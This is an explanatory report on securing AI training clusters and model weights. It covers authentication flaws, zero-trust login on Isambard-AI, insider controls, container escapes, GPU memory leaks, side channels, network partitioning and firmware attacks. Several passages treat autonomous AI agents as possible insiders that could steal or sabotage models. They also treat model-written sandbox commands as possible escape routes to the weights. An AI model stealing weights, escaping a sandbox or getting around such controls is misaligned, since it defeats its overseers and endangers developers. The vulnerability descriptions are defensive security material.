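*CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) disclosed a flaw that made the theft easier. A user who could already run programs on a machine could make MUNGE leak key material from its memory by sending it a malformed message. An ordinary account on a login node would probably have been enough. NIST's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail* lists versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 as vulnerable and notes that credentials forged with the leaked key could impersonate any user, including root. An intruder could then pose as a training engineer and submit a job that reads the engineer's checkpoints.

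Updating MUNGE fixes the flaw, but a key that someone has already copied will still work. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, therefore advised its members to generate new keys as a precaution, which means replacing the old key on every host that uses it.

Since version 23.11, Slurm has offered its own replacement for MUNGE. Switching to it removes the faulty program, but the replacement has the same weakness as MUNGE because all hosts must still share one key, according to Debian's copy of the Slurm documentation.

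Digital signatures avoid the weakness by using one key to sign and another to check, so a machine that only checks signatures has no key that could forge one. Slurm can accept tokens signed this way from an outside login system, but only at the point of entry. As SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* explains, a job that has entered Slurm runs with the full trust given to its user, and Slurm uses MUNGE or its own plugin for all later authentication.

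In Kubernetes, programs run under identities called service accounts, and an administrator attaches roles to each account. A role is a list of permitted actions, such as viewing running jobs or starting new ones. Someone who steals an account's token gets only that account's permissions.

Role-based access control helps more when administrators define the roles narrowly. A user who may start containers in one namespace of a Kubernetes cluster can usually run them under any service account in that namespace and gain that account's permissions. If one of those accounts can administer the whole cluster, its token is as dangerous as a leaked MUNGE key.

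### Zero trust and the Isambard-AI login

Traditional network security checks people at the border and trusts whatever is already inside. Guo and Tomlinson describe zero trust as a framework that instead assumes breaches will happen and requires continuous authentication and authorisation for every user, device, application and workflow. An attacker who compromises a component authorised to read the weights could still steal the model, so their claim that zero trust prevents theft even after one component is compromised is too strong.

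Isambard-AI, a British national machine in Bristol, uses zero trust for its logins. Its second phase has 5,280 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips in 1,320 nodes, which makes it a large AI training cluster, but its users are researchers from many institutions rather than one developer's staff. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) explain in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC Digital* that traditional centres create accounts and manage passwords or keys for every user. The Isambard team didn't want to hold users' credentials.

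To log in, a researcher runs a small program on her laptop that opens a web page. MyAccessID, a single sign-on service for European research, then sends her to her own university to prove who she is. MyAccessID is the main login method for both Isambard-AI and Dawn, the AI machine at Cambridge, according to NFCS NetworkPlus' *Exploring the governance requirements for enabling UK DRIs to adopt MyAccessID* (2025).

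Isambard's own system then checks which projects the user belongs to. If she belongs to at least one, a certificate authority, a service that certifies keys as trusted, signs her public SSH key. The certificate lasts 12 hours and lets her pass through a bastion host to a login node, where she has a separate account for each project.

Administrators authenticate through a different identity provider and connect over a private network, and each administrator's role limits which parts of the system they can reach. An administrator who also does research has a separate user account for that work, as AC-6(5) recommends.

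The certificates fix a problem that made the 2020 intrusions hard to contain. An ordinary public key stays valid on a server until somebody removes it, and WAYF's *SSH access for web-based federated logins* points out that such keys can admit users who have lost their rights. With certificates, a user can renew her access only while she has a valid login at her institution and permission to use the machine. A private key copied from her laptop stops working once the certificate expires.

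The design also concentrates trust in the certificate authority's signing key. Anyone who steals it can issue certificates in any user's name, much like a thief with the MUNGE key. One remedy is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key. WAYF described this arrangement for the shared login to Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers, which was scheduled to launch in April 2026.

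Federation makes the cluster depend on its users' universities as well. If a university protects accounts badly or is slow to close a former employee's account, Isambard is exposed too, although its own project list provides a second check. MyAccessID UK reports that the teams at Bristol and Cambridge have been assessed under CAF, the British government's framework for judging cyber security. This offers some reassurance, but an assessment of designs and procedures is weaker evidence than a test by skilled attackers.

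Critics of zero trust object mainly to the money and computing resources it requires. *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing* (Haddock, 2025) summarises an interview study in which Macaulay and Bhasker asked owners of HPC systems and other experts what adopting zero trust would involve. Encrypting traffic between all processes would require expensive staff and software to manage the keys. Continuously assessing running applications would use memory and slow them down. Automated checks on devices might also mistake a legitimate job for an attack and interrupt it.

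These are expectations that apply mostly to full zero trust, and nobody in the summary measured a slowdown. Haddock, who works for a company that sells cyber defence, still thinks sites can find a balance if they have skilled people and plan carefully.

Isambard's login suggests how to add checks without slowing training. The time-consuming ones run before a job starts, so they add some seconds to a login and nothing to a training step. The NIST draft makes a similar compromise. It accepts that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet, and suggests using private networks that outsiders can't reach instead. But zero trust was supposed to eliminate trusted internal networks like these. An intruder who has reached a compute node would meet few further checks, so both approaches answer the performance objection by giving up some of the protection.

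### Insiders and access to the weights

Login checks do little to stop insiders, who already have authorized access. Guo and Tomlinson list employees, contractors and administrators who might steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models, and they now count autonomous AI agents as insiders too.

The basic defence is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights lowers the chance that one of them will. In a hypothetical case where 200 people can copy the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. With ten people, it is about 1%.

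A company's official list of people with access to the weights is probably too short. Engineers run jobs that must load checkpoints, so ordinary file permissions also let them copy those checkpoints. Anyone with root access to a node can read the weights held in its memory. Storage and backup administrators can read the checkpoint files unless the files are encrypted with keys these administrators don't have.

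Removing engineers' direct permission to open checkpoints gives the weights only limited protection. Even if only the training job's service account may open a checkpoint, an engineer who writes the job's code can add a line that copies the file elsewhere. The access controls will allow the read because the program has permission to open the file. Protecting the weights therefore also requires control over the code that handles them.

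Two-person approval makes it harder for anyone to act alone. One person requests access to the weights or a change to the code, and the system blocks the request until a second person approves it. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the safeguards it activated in May 2025. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that AI data centres require final human approval for critical actions, but their main example is the release of a model to customers, and they don't ask for two people.

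The two-person rule is hard to apply to every read of the model weights. Upstage's training run saved more than nine checkpoints a day, and each interruption meant loading one again, often when nobody was at work. It makes more sense for two people to approve the job and its code once, and to reserve individual approval for unusual requests, such as copying weights to another system. Even then, the second person has to understand the request and feel free to refuse it. An administrator with root access to the machine that enforces the rule might be able to switch the rule off, so the people it restrains should not administer that machine.

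### A stolen laptop

Suppose a researcher working on a large language model logs in to the cluster at 9 a.m., and a thief takes her unlocked laptop at 6 p.m. that day.

On a cluster with weak access rules, an SSH key without a passphrase is enough to log in. A thief who steals a researcher's laptop with such a key on it can log in as her and read every file open to her account, which may include checkpoints from projects she left long ago. The cluster also lets users log in to compute nodes where they have no jobs, so he can connect to nodes running other people's jobs. If the site never updated MUNGE, he may be able to extract its key and impersonate root. SSH keeps a list of the other machines she uses, and he can try her key on those too. He keeps his access until an administrator removes her public key from the cluster and from each of the other machines that accept it.

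Under strong rules, the key works only with a certificate, and hers expires at nine in the evening, which gives the thief three hours. He can reach a login node and the files of her current projects, but he can't enter a compute node unless the scheduler assigns him one. The management zone is reached by a separate path and requires an administrator's account. To renew the certificate, he has to get through her university's login, where a second factor on her phone would stop him. A browser that is still signed in might let him through without it, so the university needs to end her web sessions as soon as she reports the theft.

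The cluster's operators also have to block her account, end her sessions and cancel her jobs. Blocking the account prevents new logins, and MyAccessID UK notes that providers can do this while preserving the evidence. But a certificate's expiry doesn't close an SSH connection that is already open, and a job that the thief submitted at seven will keep running under her name after nine.

Three hours may still be enough to steal a model's weights. A model with 102 billion parameters, the size of Upstage's, takes up about 204 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in 27 minutes. The 12-hour limit on the certificate won't prevent the theft if the researcher's account can read the weights and nothing limits outgoing data. Requiring a second person's approval to copy the weights would mean the thief also has to deceive one of the researcher's colleagues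 before nine o'clock.

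## Isolation: keeping users and jobs apart on shared hardware

Access control determines who may run jobs on the cluster, and isolation limits what those jobs can see or affect while they run. If the thief with the stolen laptop got a job onto a node where another team's job was running, only isolation would stop him from reading that team's data.

Clusters depend on isolation more than offices do because their users run software that nobody has checked. The draft overlay by Guo and colleagues therefore recommends isolating users to limit the harm a bad program can do.

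### Four boundaries

Operators can separate users at four levels, which differ mainly in how much of the machine the neighbours still share.

| Boundary | What neighbours still share | What typically breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts on one operating system | The kernel, the hardware, the network and the file systems | A kernel flaw that gives root access; careless file permissions |
| Containers | The kernel, the GPU driver and the hardware | A kernel flaw; a flaw in the privileged software that starts containers |
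| Virtual machines | The hypervisor and the hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor; side channels through the hardware |
| Whole machines, rented bare | The network, the storage and, from one tenant to the next, the firmware | Weak network separation; firmware that an earlier tenant altered |

The kernel separates user accounts by attaching a numeric user ID to every process and file. It checks these IDs whenever a process tries to open a file or interfere with another process. Everyone on the machine shares one kernel, so a flaw that gives one user root access ends the separation for all of them.

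Even without a vulnerability, Linux also lets users see a lot about each other, such as the names of their processes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre has closed many of these gaps so that each user seems to have a personal machine. Its nodes hide other people's processes, and the scheduler gives each node to one user at a time. A firewall checks which user owns the program at each end of a connection, and file settings stop users from accidentally giving everyone access to their files. The scheduler also limits access to each accelerator to the user assigned to it. All of these protections still depend on one kernel, and a firewall in the kernel can't inspect RDMA traffic that bypasses the kernel.

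A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and gives it a view of the machine limited to its own files, processes and network connections. The program is still an ordinary process on the host's kernel, so containers start quickly and run with little slowdown, which is why AI developers like them.

Each virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine among them. A tenant who gains root access inside one virtual machine controls only that one. To reach a neighbour, the tenant needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which exposes much less to attack than a Linux kernel does. Clouds often assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the tenant's own driver then controls the GPU almost as directly as it would on a physical server.

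When a provider rents out whole machines, tenants don't share a node. But each tenant gets root access to the hardware, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that this makes it feasible to attack the firmware that starts the server. Renting a whole machine therefore gives a tenant the best protection from other current tenants, but perhaps the worst from previous ones, who could have tampered with the firmware.

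### Escapes from Nvidia's container software

A program in a container needs the host's driver files and a connection to the device to use the host's GPUs. On Nvidia machines, the Nvidia Container Toolkit usually sets these up while the container starts. Because the toolkit runs with root privileges on the host and handles container images that tenants supply, a bug in it can give a tenant control of the whole node.

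One such mistake, CVE-2024-0132, was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, according to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The toolkit checked that something was safe and used it a moment later, so an attacker who changed it in between could get access to the host's file system. The flaw affected the default configuration of version 1.16.1 and earlier, but not sites that used the newer Container Device Interface to give containers their GPUs. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and the company had to repair a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-23359, in early 2025.

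In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a different mistake in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. The toolkit runs small programs called hooks while it prepares a container, and a malicious image could influence one of them to gain root access to the host. The exploit took three lines of build instructions and a malicious library, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. Wiz's researchers had already demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin and earned $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

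On 1 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed and patched another flaw in the toolkit. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* classes it as another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An attacker needs only low privileges but must get the timing right, which makes the attack complex. Red Hat, which distributes the toolkit with its version of Linux, offers no workaround that meets its standards, so updating is the only fix it supports.

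| Flaw | Type | Toolkit versions affected | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Check, then use | Up to 1.16.1 | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Check, then use | Up to 1.17.3 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Unsafe hook | Up to 1.17.7 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Check, then use | Up to 1.19.0 | 8.5 (preliminary) | 1.19.1 |

Sites that run GPUs under Kubernetes often install the toolkit through the GPU Operator, which must be updated separately. BeyondMachines reports that GPU Operator 25.3.1 fixed CVE-2025-23266. For the 2026 flaw, Wiz advises upgrading to a version later than 26.3.1.

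Wiz called the toolkit the backbone of many managed AI services at all the major cloud providers, but the number of customers an attacker could have reached also depends on how each provider separates them. If a provider puts each customer's containers inside that customer's own virtual machine, an attacker who escapes a container can reach only that customer's other work. The danger is greatest where containers from different customers share a kernel, an arrangement that TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) singled out.

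No known attack appears to have used these flaws. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 in July 2025, although it rated the possible technical impact as total. The threat-monitoring company OffSeq lists no reports of exploitation for the 2026 flaw either. This is weak reassurance, because a quiet escape on a shared node could easily go unreported.

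Three of the four flaws are of the same type, and the toolkit probably has more of that type. Operators should update quickly, but they should also avoid making a container the only barrier between tenants who don't trust each other.

### Sharing an accelerator

A large training job keeps all its GPUs busy, so operators have no reason to share them with other jobs. Smaller jobs, such as experiments and inference, often need only part of a GPU, and Guo and Tomlinson note that operators may allocate fractions of accelerators to get more use out of them.

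Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own compute units and share of the memory and cache. Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on the whole GPU. It is more flexible, but it reserves no memory for each program, and a fault in one can bring down the others. MIG is better for tenants who don't trust each other, but its parts still share a power supply and a connection to the host, so they aren't as separate as two GPUs.

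Jobs also share hardware when they run on it one after another. When a job ends, its data may stay in the accelerator's memory until something overwrites it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears the memory properly, the next tenant may be able to read what is left, which could include parts of a model.

LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, let one program read data that another had left in the chip. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed it in January 2024. The affected chips did not clear their local memory, a small working area inside the chip, between programs. The researchers ran a language model with seven billion parameters on an AMD desktop GPU and used a second program to read the data left behind. They collected about 181 MB for each question put to the model, enough to reconstruct its answers with high precision.

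The attacker in that experiment had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. Trail of Bits did not find the leak on the Nvidia GPUs it tested, which limits the relevance of LeftoverLocals to most large training clusters. AMD, which also makes data-centre accelerators, responded with an operating mode that prevents programs from running side by side and clears leftover data between them. The mode is off by default, so affected AMD hardware is protected only if an administrator has turned it on.

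NIST's safeguard for leftover data is SC-4. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues add one sentence to it for the computing zone, saying that a site should make sure user data in an accelerator is cleared before the next user gets the device, but they leave the method to the site. LeftoverLocals shows why the method matters, because an operator could wipe a GPU's main memory and miss the local memory inside the chip.

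Clearing a B200's main memory should take about 24 milliseconds, because the GPU can overwrite all 192 GB at roughly 8 terabytes per second. Resetting the GPU takes only seconds, which is negligible between jobs that run for hours.

SC-4 also has limits that the overlay doesn't remove. According to CSF Tools' *SC-4*, the control doesn't cover covert channels or traces of data that remain after nominal deletion. A cluster could therefore satisfy SC-4 while users sharing its hardware still learned about each other from how that hardware behaves.

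### Side channels between neighbours

A side channel reveals information through an effect such as timing. Suppose an attacker's program and a victim's program share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the victim's program loads something new, it pushes out some of the attacker's data, and the attacker's next read of that data takes slightly longer. By timing many reads, the attacker can work out when and how the victim uses memory.

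*Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) showed that a program on one GPU can spy on a program running on another GPU in the same server. The attack was tested on an Nvidia DGX-1, an eight-GPU machine from 2016. NVLink gives the GPUs access to each other's memory, so the attacker could compete for space in the cache of the victim's GPU. The attacker could then identify, with high accuracy, which of a small set of known programs the victim was running.

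Identifying which program is running reveals much less than copying a model would. The attacker also had to be running on the same server at the same time as the victim, and to have worked out the layout of the GPU's cache in advance. A busier machine or a newer chip would make both harder, but newer hardware may still have such side channels.

The same researchers also built a covert channel, in which a program on one GPU deliberately sends data to a program on another through the cache. It carried about 4 MB per second, so moving the 204 GB of weights in a model the size of Upstage's would take about 14 hours. The attacker would need a program inside the victim's job to send the data. Someone with that much access usually has easier ways to get data out, so a covert channel is useful mainly when the operator has blocked those.

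If each tenant gets whole servers, tenants no longer share caches or the NVLink connections inside a node. In racks where NVLink joins 72 GPUs, the operator has to keep tenants apart within the rack or rent the whole rack to one tenant. Guo and Tomlinson also mention power and thermal attacks, which may affect tenants on separate servers because the servers in a rack share power and cooling.

### Memory keys and network partitions

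Even tenants with separate servers usually share the fast network. RDMA makes this risky because it reads and writes a node's memory without involving that node's processor, so the processor cannot block the access.

The main protection is a 32-bit memory key. A program registers a region of its memory with its network card, which returns the key. The program sends the key and the region's address to a partner it trusts. When the partner reads or writes the region, its network card includes both in the request. The owner's card carries out the request only if the key matches and the request stays inside the region.

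Blind guessing works poorly because a 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values and a wrong one normally breaks the connection, forcing the attacker to set up another. But *ReDMArk* (2021) found that several RDMA devices generated their keys in predictable ways, so an attacker who had seen one key could narrow down the next. The keys also cross the network unencrypted, so anyone who can observe the traffic can read them. Although the keys work well against programming errors, they offer little protection against a determined intruder on the same network.

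Operators have to control which machines can exchange packets. InfiniBand does this with partitions. A program called the subnet manager gives each port a list of 16-bit partition keys, and the port drops packets whose key is not on its list. One bit of the key marks the port as a full or limited member of the partition. Limited members can exchange packets with full members but not with each other, so an operator can let many tenants reach one storage server without letting them reach one another.

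Every InfiniBand packet shows its partition key, so the protection depends on who can change the lists of keys each port accepts. A separate management key protects each port's settings, but a port whose management key is zero accepts changes without checking. A tenant with root access to a bare-metal machine may be able to send management packets, so an operator who rents out such machines should set nonzero management keys and also have the switches enforce the partitions.

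### Kubernetes on Isambard-AI

In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe how hard it is to add this kind of separation to a working AI supercomputer. They wanted to use Kubernetes on part of Isambard-AI to provide a secure environment for research on sensitive data, such as medical records, and to host AI models for researchers, including users from the UK's AI Security Institute.

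Kubernetes normally separates tenants with network policies, rules about which containers may connect to each other. These policies apply to ordinary IP traffic that passes through the kernel, but RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel. Without changes, containers on the same Isambard-AI node would share access to the network card, and the policies would do little to stop an RDMA connection between tenants.

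Isambard-AI's network, HPE's Slingshot, has its own numbered partitions, and its switches deliver packets only within the same partition. On each node, a permission list determines who may use the network card and in which partitions. Slurm manages this list for its jobs, but Kubernetes had no equivalent.

The team adopted a design published in 2025 by other researchers, some of them at HPE. It ties each permission to a container's network namespace, the kernel's record of which network devices the container can see. A tenant may be able to change his user ID inside a container, but he can't change the namespace from there, since the system outside assigns it.

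A user labels a job as needing the fast network, and a service reserves a partition number for it. When Kubernetes creates the job's containers, a plugin gives each one permission to use only that number. The network card then marks every packet the container sends, and the switches discard any packet addressed to a different partition. When the job ends, the plugin deletes the permissions so the number can go to someone else.

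Watson and colleagues first confirmed that two containers with the same number could communicate, both on one node and across two. Communication stopped when they changed one container's number. In what they call a preliminary penetration test, they gave a third container the number and permission ID of one of the first two and had it try to eavesdrop. The attempt failed because the third container was in the wrong namespace.

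The isolation had almost no effect on speed. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds under Kubernetes with or without it, compared with 2.22 microseconds outside Kubernetes. The team attributes the added delay under Kubernetes to the way it routes traffic between containers and the host. For large messages, the connection reached its full 200 gigabits per second in every case. These results weaken the argument that performance rules out strict separation on a fast network.

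To use the network card, a job also had to run in a privileged part of the Kubernetes cluster, where containers may mount directories from the host. Watson and colleagues say that this leaves a broad attack surface and undermines the intended isolation. An attacker who can reach the host's files from a container may not need to break the network partition.

The hardware also limits how many isolated containers a node can hold, because each container's permission takes up one of only three pools of resources that a network card offers to users. Partition numbers ran low because the system kept a finished job's number reserved until someone deleted the job's record. The team now deletes those records automatically after a set time. The program that connects devices to containers had seen no activity for more than a year and probably has no maintainer, so there may be nobody to fix a security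 flaw in it.

The isolation also depends on the label. A user who forgot to add it would get no partition, so the team built the label into the templates for research jobs and added a rule that automatically applies it to every Ray cluster.

The tests give good evidence that the design works as intended, but much weaker evidence that it would hold against a skilled attacker, because the system's builders ran the tests themselves and ran only a handful. Watson and colleagues describe their work as a baseline that needs hardening before production use.

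### Shared storage

Tenants who can't reach each other over the network may still share a file system. File permissions may not keep one tenant from accessing another's files, because the storage system relies on the connected machines to identify users correctly.

In the Network File System (NFS), a common way to share files, the server exports a directory to a list of machines. In NFS's traditional mode, the server accepts the user ID that each machine sends, so a tenant with root access to one of those machines can switch to another user's ID and open that user's files. Many servers treat requests from root as if they came from a user with no rights, but this doesn't stop a tenant who has switched to another user's ID.

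File permissions are therefore enough only if the operator controls every client machine. If tenants have root access, the operator should export only each tenant's own directory to that tenant's machines, or require cryptographic proof of a user's identity. Parallel file systems need similar restrictions. Lustre, for example, can confine a group of client machines to one part of the file system and translate their user IDs.

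Watson and colleagues avoided the problem for now by storing data in encrypted volumes on the nodes' own drives, so storage grows only when the team adds nodes. They have left for later work scalable storage that several tenants can share, which suggests it is harder to build than the network isolation.

### Three parties who don't trust each other

A tenant may distrust the operator as well as other tenants. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" between tenants, model owners and the operators of AI data centres. For example, a hospital may want to use a cloud provider's machines to run a company's proprietary model on patient records. The hospital doesn't want the company or the provider to see the records, and the company doesn't want the hospital or the provider to copy its weights. The provider needs to know that neither is running code that could attack its machines.

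These aims conflict. The provider could look for malicious code by inspecting memory and network traffic, but that would expose the records and the weights. If the customers encrypt everything, the provider can't see what they are doing, and an attacker could use the same encryption to avoid detection.

None of the four boundaries resolves the conflict, because the operator controls all of them. It administers the kernel or the hypervisor, and on a bare machine it still has the management controller. The boundaries protect tenants from each other and the operator from its tenants, but not tenants from the operator. Confidential computing is meant to provide that protection by processing data in memory the operator can't read, but its guarantees depend on the hardware.

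The secure research environment on Isambard-AI partly addresses the problem by dividing responsibilities. The institution that holds the data controls the workloads and who may use them, while Bristol supplies the machines. Jobs run in an isolated cluster with no direct public connection, and requests reach it only through a proxy. The cluster is meant to be opaque to the host system as well as to other tenants. But Watson and colleagues tested it against a neighbouring container, not a dishonest administrator, so the data holder still has to trust Bristol's administrators.

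### Handing a node to the next tenant

Suppose an AI start-up has rented a bare-metal eight-GPU server for a month, with root access, and a hospital will use it next. The operator has to assume the start-up could have changed anything on it. A reasonable order of work would be:

1. Stop the old work. The scheduler takes the node out of service, ends every remaining process and session, and closes the start-up's logins.
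2. Disconnect the node. The operator removes it from the start-up's network partition and storage exports, and cancels any passwords or tokens stored on it. The partition number stays reserved until no machine is using it.
3. Check the firmware. Using the management network, the operator compares the firmware on the main board, management controller, GPUs and network cards with approved versions, reinstalls anything doubtful, and changes the controller's passwords.
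4. Start a trusted cleaning system. It clears main memory and the GPUs, including the working memory inside each chip, and resets the GPUs.
5. Erase the local drives. Overwriting a hypothetical 30 TB at 5 GB per second would take 100 minutes, so it is quicker to encrypt the drives from the beginning and destroy the key.
6. Load a clean operating system image with current versions of the driver and the container toolkit.
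7. Connect the node to the hospital's partition and storage, then test that it can't reach the start-up's machines or files.
8. Record the results and return the node to the scheduler. If any check failed, the node stays out of service.

The firmware check comes before the cleaning because altered firmware could interfere with the cleaning software or report an erasure that never happened. The node joins the new network last so that anything the previous tenant left behind cannot reach the hospital's other machines.

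The operator can shorten the list when tenants have fewer privileges. A tenant in a virtual machine without direct control of hardware has little chance to alter firmware, so the operator might check the firmware on a schedule instead of at every handover. If two employees of the same company use the node one after the other under ordinary accounts, the scheduler can end the first employee's processes and clear the accelerators and temporary files in seconds.

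### When a developer has the cluster to itself

When a frontier developer rents or owns a whole cluster, no rival's jobs run beside its own. Side channels then matter much less, because outsiders have no program on the machine through which to exploit them. Data left in memory also matters less, although a rented cluster still needs a full wipe before the first job and after the last.

A developer's cluster is still a shared system if hundreds of engineers have accounts on it. UpGuard's *SC-4* notes that the control doesn't address single-user systems, but a company with many users shouldn't count as one user. If one engineer may read the weights of an unreleased model and another may not, leftover data in a GPU can expose those weights to the second engineer, just as it can expose one company's data to another. The draft overlay supports this reading, since Guo and colleagues suggest separating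 different programs and projects on the same system.

Container escapes remain a serious risk even when every tenant is trustworthy, because an engineer might download a public image or package that somebody has tampered with, as users of the fake PyTorch component did in 2022. The container should confine the damage to that engineer's own job, but an attacker who escapes it controls the node and can try to read the model weights in its memory.

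The same applies to code that models write, such as the commands that Beam ran in sandboxes during its training. A developer can't review all of those commands in advance, so it should treat them like a stranger's program. Reflection kept the sandboxes apart from the inference servers that held the weights, so a program that escaped its sandbox would still have had to cross a network to reach the weights. Running both on one node would remove that second barrier.

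RDMA may be a bigger problem on a private cluster than on a shared one. A cloud provider has to partition its network to keep customers apart, but a developer that trusts everyone on its cluster may put all the nodes in one large partition. An intruder on any node can then try to reach the memory of all the others. Separate partitions for training, experiments and inference would confine the intruder to one of them, and the Bristol measurements suggest that partitioning need not slow the jobs down.

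Jobs can also still overload shared storage by accident, as Upstage's did. Unless the developer owns and runs the building, it also remains exposed to the operator. Renting every machine in a cluster removes other tenants, but the provider's administrators can still access the management controllers beneath the operating system.

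## Trust in hardware and firmware below the operating system

The operating system enforces login rules, file permissions and container isolation, but it relies on firmware, which starts first. The firmware prepares the processor and memory, chooses which operating system to load, and can alter that system before it runs. Security programs start later and get most of their information about the hardware through the firmware, so an intruder who controls the firmware can hide from them.

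Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove an intruder who has altered the firmware, because firmware sits in flash chips on the circuit boards and a reinstallation writes only to the disk. Diskless nodes have the same weakness, since altered firmware could tamper with each fresh system image as it loads. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. They list network cards, GPUs and storage controllers as components an attacker could alter, along with the server's start-up firmware and its baseboard management controller (BMC).

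### The baseboard management controller

The BMC is a complete second computer with its own processor, memory, flash storage, Linux system and user accounts (Moore, *Lights Out*, 2026). Standby power keeps it running whenever the server is plugged in, so administrators can reach it before the server starts and after it shuts down. A single login gives them access to the server's screen and keyboard, as well as the restart, boot and firmware controls. On some older HPE servers, the BMC can also read and write part of the main memory without the operating system detecting it.

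Operators usually protect BMCs with a separate management network, but this can fail in ways that a network diagram doesn't show. Many servers let the BMC share the host's network port instead of using its own. The switch's rules for the server's ordinary traffic then also determine who can reach the BMC. Moore notes that a command can change a BMC from one port arrangement to the other.

An attacker can also reach a BMC from inside the server. On some widely used controllers, the internal connections to the host require no password, so someone with root access to the host can use them to create an administrator account on the controller. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that GPU clouds may connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, so an attacker who captures one controller could reach others.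 An operator can reduce this risk by letting each BMC exchange traffic only with the administrators' machines.

Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows how weak the software on these controllers can be. Nvidia's researchers examined an American Megatrends (AMI) firmware package that many server makers use. Without the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits.

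Some of the flaws concerned passwords. IPMI, an old protocol for sending commands to BMCs, reveals a value derived from a user's password before login is complete, and an attacker can test guesses against it offline. The attacker needs a valid username, but could work one out from response times, because the controller stopped comparing usernames at the first wrong letter. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them.

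Another flaw let someone without an account run code on the baseboard management controller (BMC). Nvidia said the flaw was not difficult to exploit because the firmware lacked defences that are standard in modern operating systems, such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses. The researchers then used the BMC to take over the host. They changed its boot settings through the remote console and got a command line without entering a password.

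AMI has fixed these bugs, and Nvidia tested firmware, not a live cluster. But researchers are still finding such flaws. Moore used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and reports 123 confirmed findings. His 2026 scan of the public internet found 83,659 BMCs, although operators have had official warnings about them since 2013. Of the 40,634 machines that answered IPMI requests, 59% sent the password-derived value to any requester. These machines belong to all kinds of owners, so the figure isn't an estimate for AI clusters. It does support the complaint by Neal Ziring, a technical director at the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA, that organisations frequently overlook defences for these controllers.

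### CVE-2024-54085

The best-documented BMC flaw, in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, let a remote attacker skip the login and gain full administrative control. The firmware trusted requests that appeared to come from the server's own host, and an attacker could forge that appearance by changing the address information in a web request.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists what that control permits. An attacker could install malicious firmware, damage hardware by raising its voltage, or restart the server in an endless loop that the operator can stop only by going to the machine. On a training cluster, repeatedly restarting a few nodes would be enough to delay the whole job. The list describes possible attacks rather than observed ones, and Eclypsium has an interest in stressing the danger because it discovered the flaw and sells firmware security.

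On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, citing "evidence of active exploitation". NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the date by which US federal agencies had to act. CISA's alert doesn't name victims or attackers, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw against an AI cluster.

Attackers had targeted BMCs before this flaw became the first of its kind in CISA's catalogue. Moore traces ransomware's use of BMC weaknesses back to 2018. In 2021, researchers found iLOBleed, malware in HPE's controllers that could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and remained, so the firmware version a controller reports is poor evidence that the controller is clean.

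### UEFI and Secure Boot

UEFI is the firmware that initialises the main processor and loads the operating system. An attacker can plant code either in the part of a disk that UEFI reads at start-up or in a flash chip on the motherboard. Code in the flash chip survives even if the owner replaces the disk. A tenant who rents a whole server could plant such code, and Guo and Tomlinson note that an attacker who has taken over the server's BMC could too.

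Secure Boot is meant to stop altered software from starting. UEFI checks the digital signature on the next program in the start-up sequence and refuses to run it if no approved party signed it. Nvidia's researchers switched Secure Boot off from the BMC by writing directly to the motherboard's flash chip. A password on the UEFI settings would block someone who tries to change them through the remote console, but probably not someone who can rewrite the chip.

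### Root of trust, measured boot and attestation

Because altered firmware can falsely report that it is unaltered, a check has to start from something the attacker can't alter. This is the root of trust, a hardware component assumed to be sound. A common example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores secret keys and records measurements. Each measurement is a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the software changes at all.

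Measured boot and attestation on a training node work as follows:

1. When the power comes on, a small program that nobody can rewrite measures the first piece of firmware and sends the result to the TPM. Only then does that firmware run.
2. Each stage measures the next before starting it, from the firmware to the program that loads the operating system and then to the kernel.
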